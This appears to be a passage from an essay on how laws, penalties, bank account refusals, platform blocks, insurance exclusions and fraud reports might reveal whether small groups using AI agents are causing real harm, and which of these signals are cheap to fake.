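A law is hard to fake because anyone can look it up in an official register, but announcing or proposing one takes little effort. A legislator can file a bill in an afternoon and get national attention for it, as happened when the comedian Stephen Colbert devoted a monologue to Ohio's personhood bill. Lawmakers may also risk little by voting for a bill. Oklahoma's House passed its bill on AI consciousness by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but the bill forbids something that nobody does. A company that wants strict identity rules can also pay lobbyists to exaggerate the danger, which will often cost far less than competing with the small firms the rules would burden.

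Penalties are harder to impose just for show, since someone has to pay them and can appeal, but it still matters who is penalized. Mills reported that China's internet regulator had sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for violating rules on labeling AI content. Both apps belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, so these sanctions are not evidence that small groups had become a problem.

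### Banks, platforms and insurers

Private organizations can tighten their rules faster than legislatures can, because they don't need a vote or a consultation. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories on February 20, 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, because people were sending so many machine-written ones. But the senders gained very little, so a private restriction may show only that many people are trying something, not that it works.

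Banks could provide better evidence, because an agent that earns money usually needs an account. An analyst would need separate refusal rates for small and large firms, since total refusals can rise for reasons unrelated to agents. British banks closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016–17 and about 343,000 in 2021–22, before anyone was using AI agents, and rules against money laundering probably explain much of the increase. If banks refused accounts to 12 percent of firms with fewer than 50 people, up from 4 percent, while the rate for large firms stayed at 1 percent, something about small firms would have changed. Banks rarely publish such figures, so a regulator would have to collect them.

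Platforms can demand identity checks or block agents, as Amazon and JPMorgan have done. These decisions are quick and fairly easy to observe, since agents stop working. But a platform may be protecting its own sales rather than responding to abuse. If it introduced a check only for new sellers after a documented wave of fake accounts, that would be better evidence that it is responding to abuse than a general ban on agents.

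Insurers have more to lose from a false alarm, because excluding a risk can drive customers away. In January 2026, the data company Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms in the United States, introduced optional wording that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The exclusions can apply to businesses of any size, and insurers may not yet know how to price the risk. Prices would reveal more than exclusions. If insurers began charging a five-person firm using AI agents as much as a thousand-person company, they would be treating the two as able to do similar harm.

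Reports of fraud also arrive long before most laws. US banks generally must report suspicious activity within 30 days of detecting it, and the FTC published its 2024 figures in March 2025. Consumers reported losing $12.5 billion that year, 25 percent more than in 2023, although the number of reports barely changed. But victims seldom know whether a scam was run by five people with agents or by one of the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal organizations keep thousands of people at work. Court records can show the team's size, though often years after the theft.
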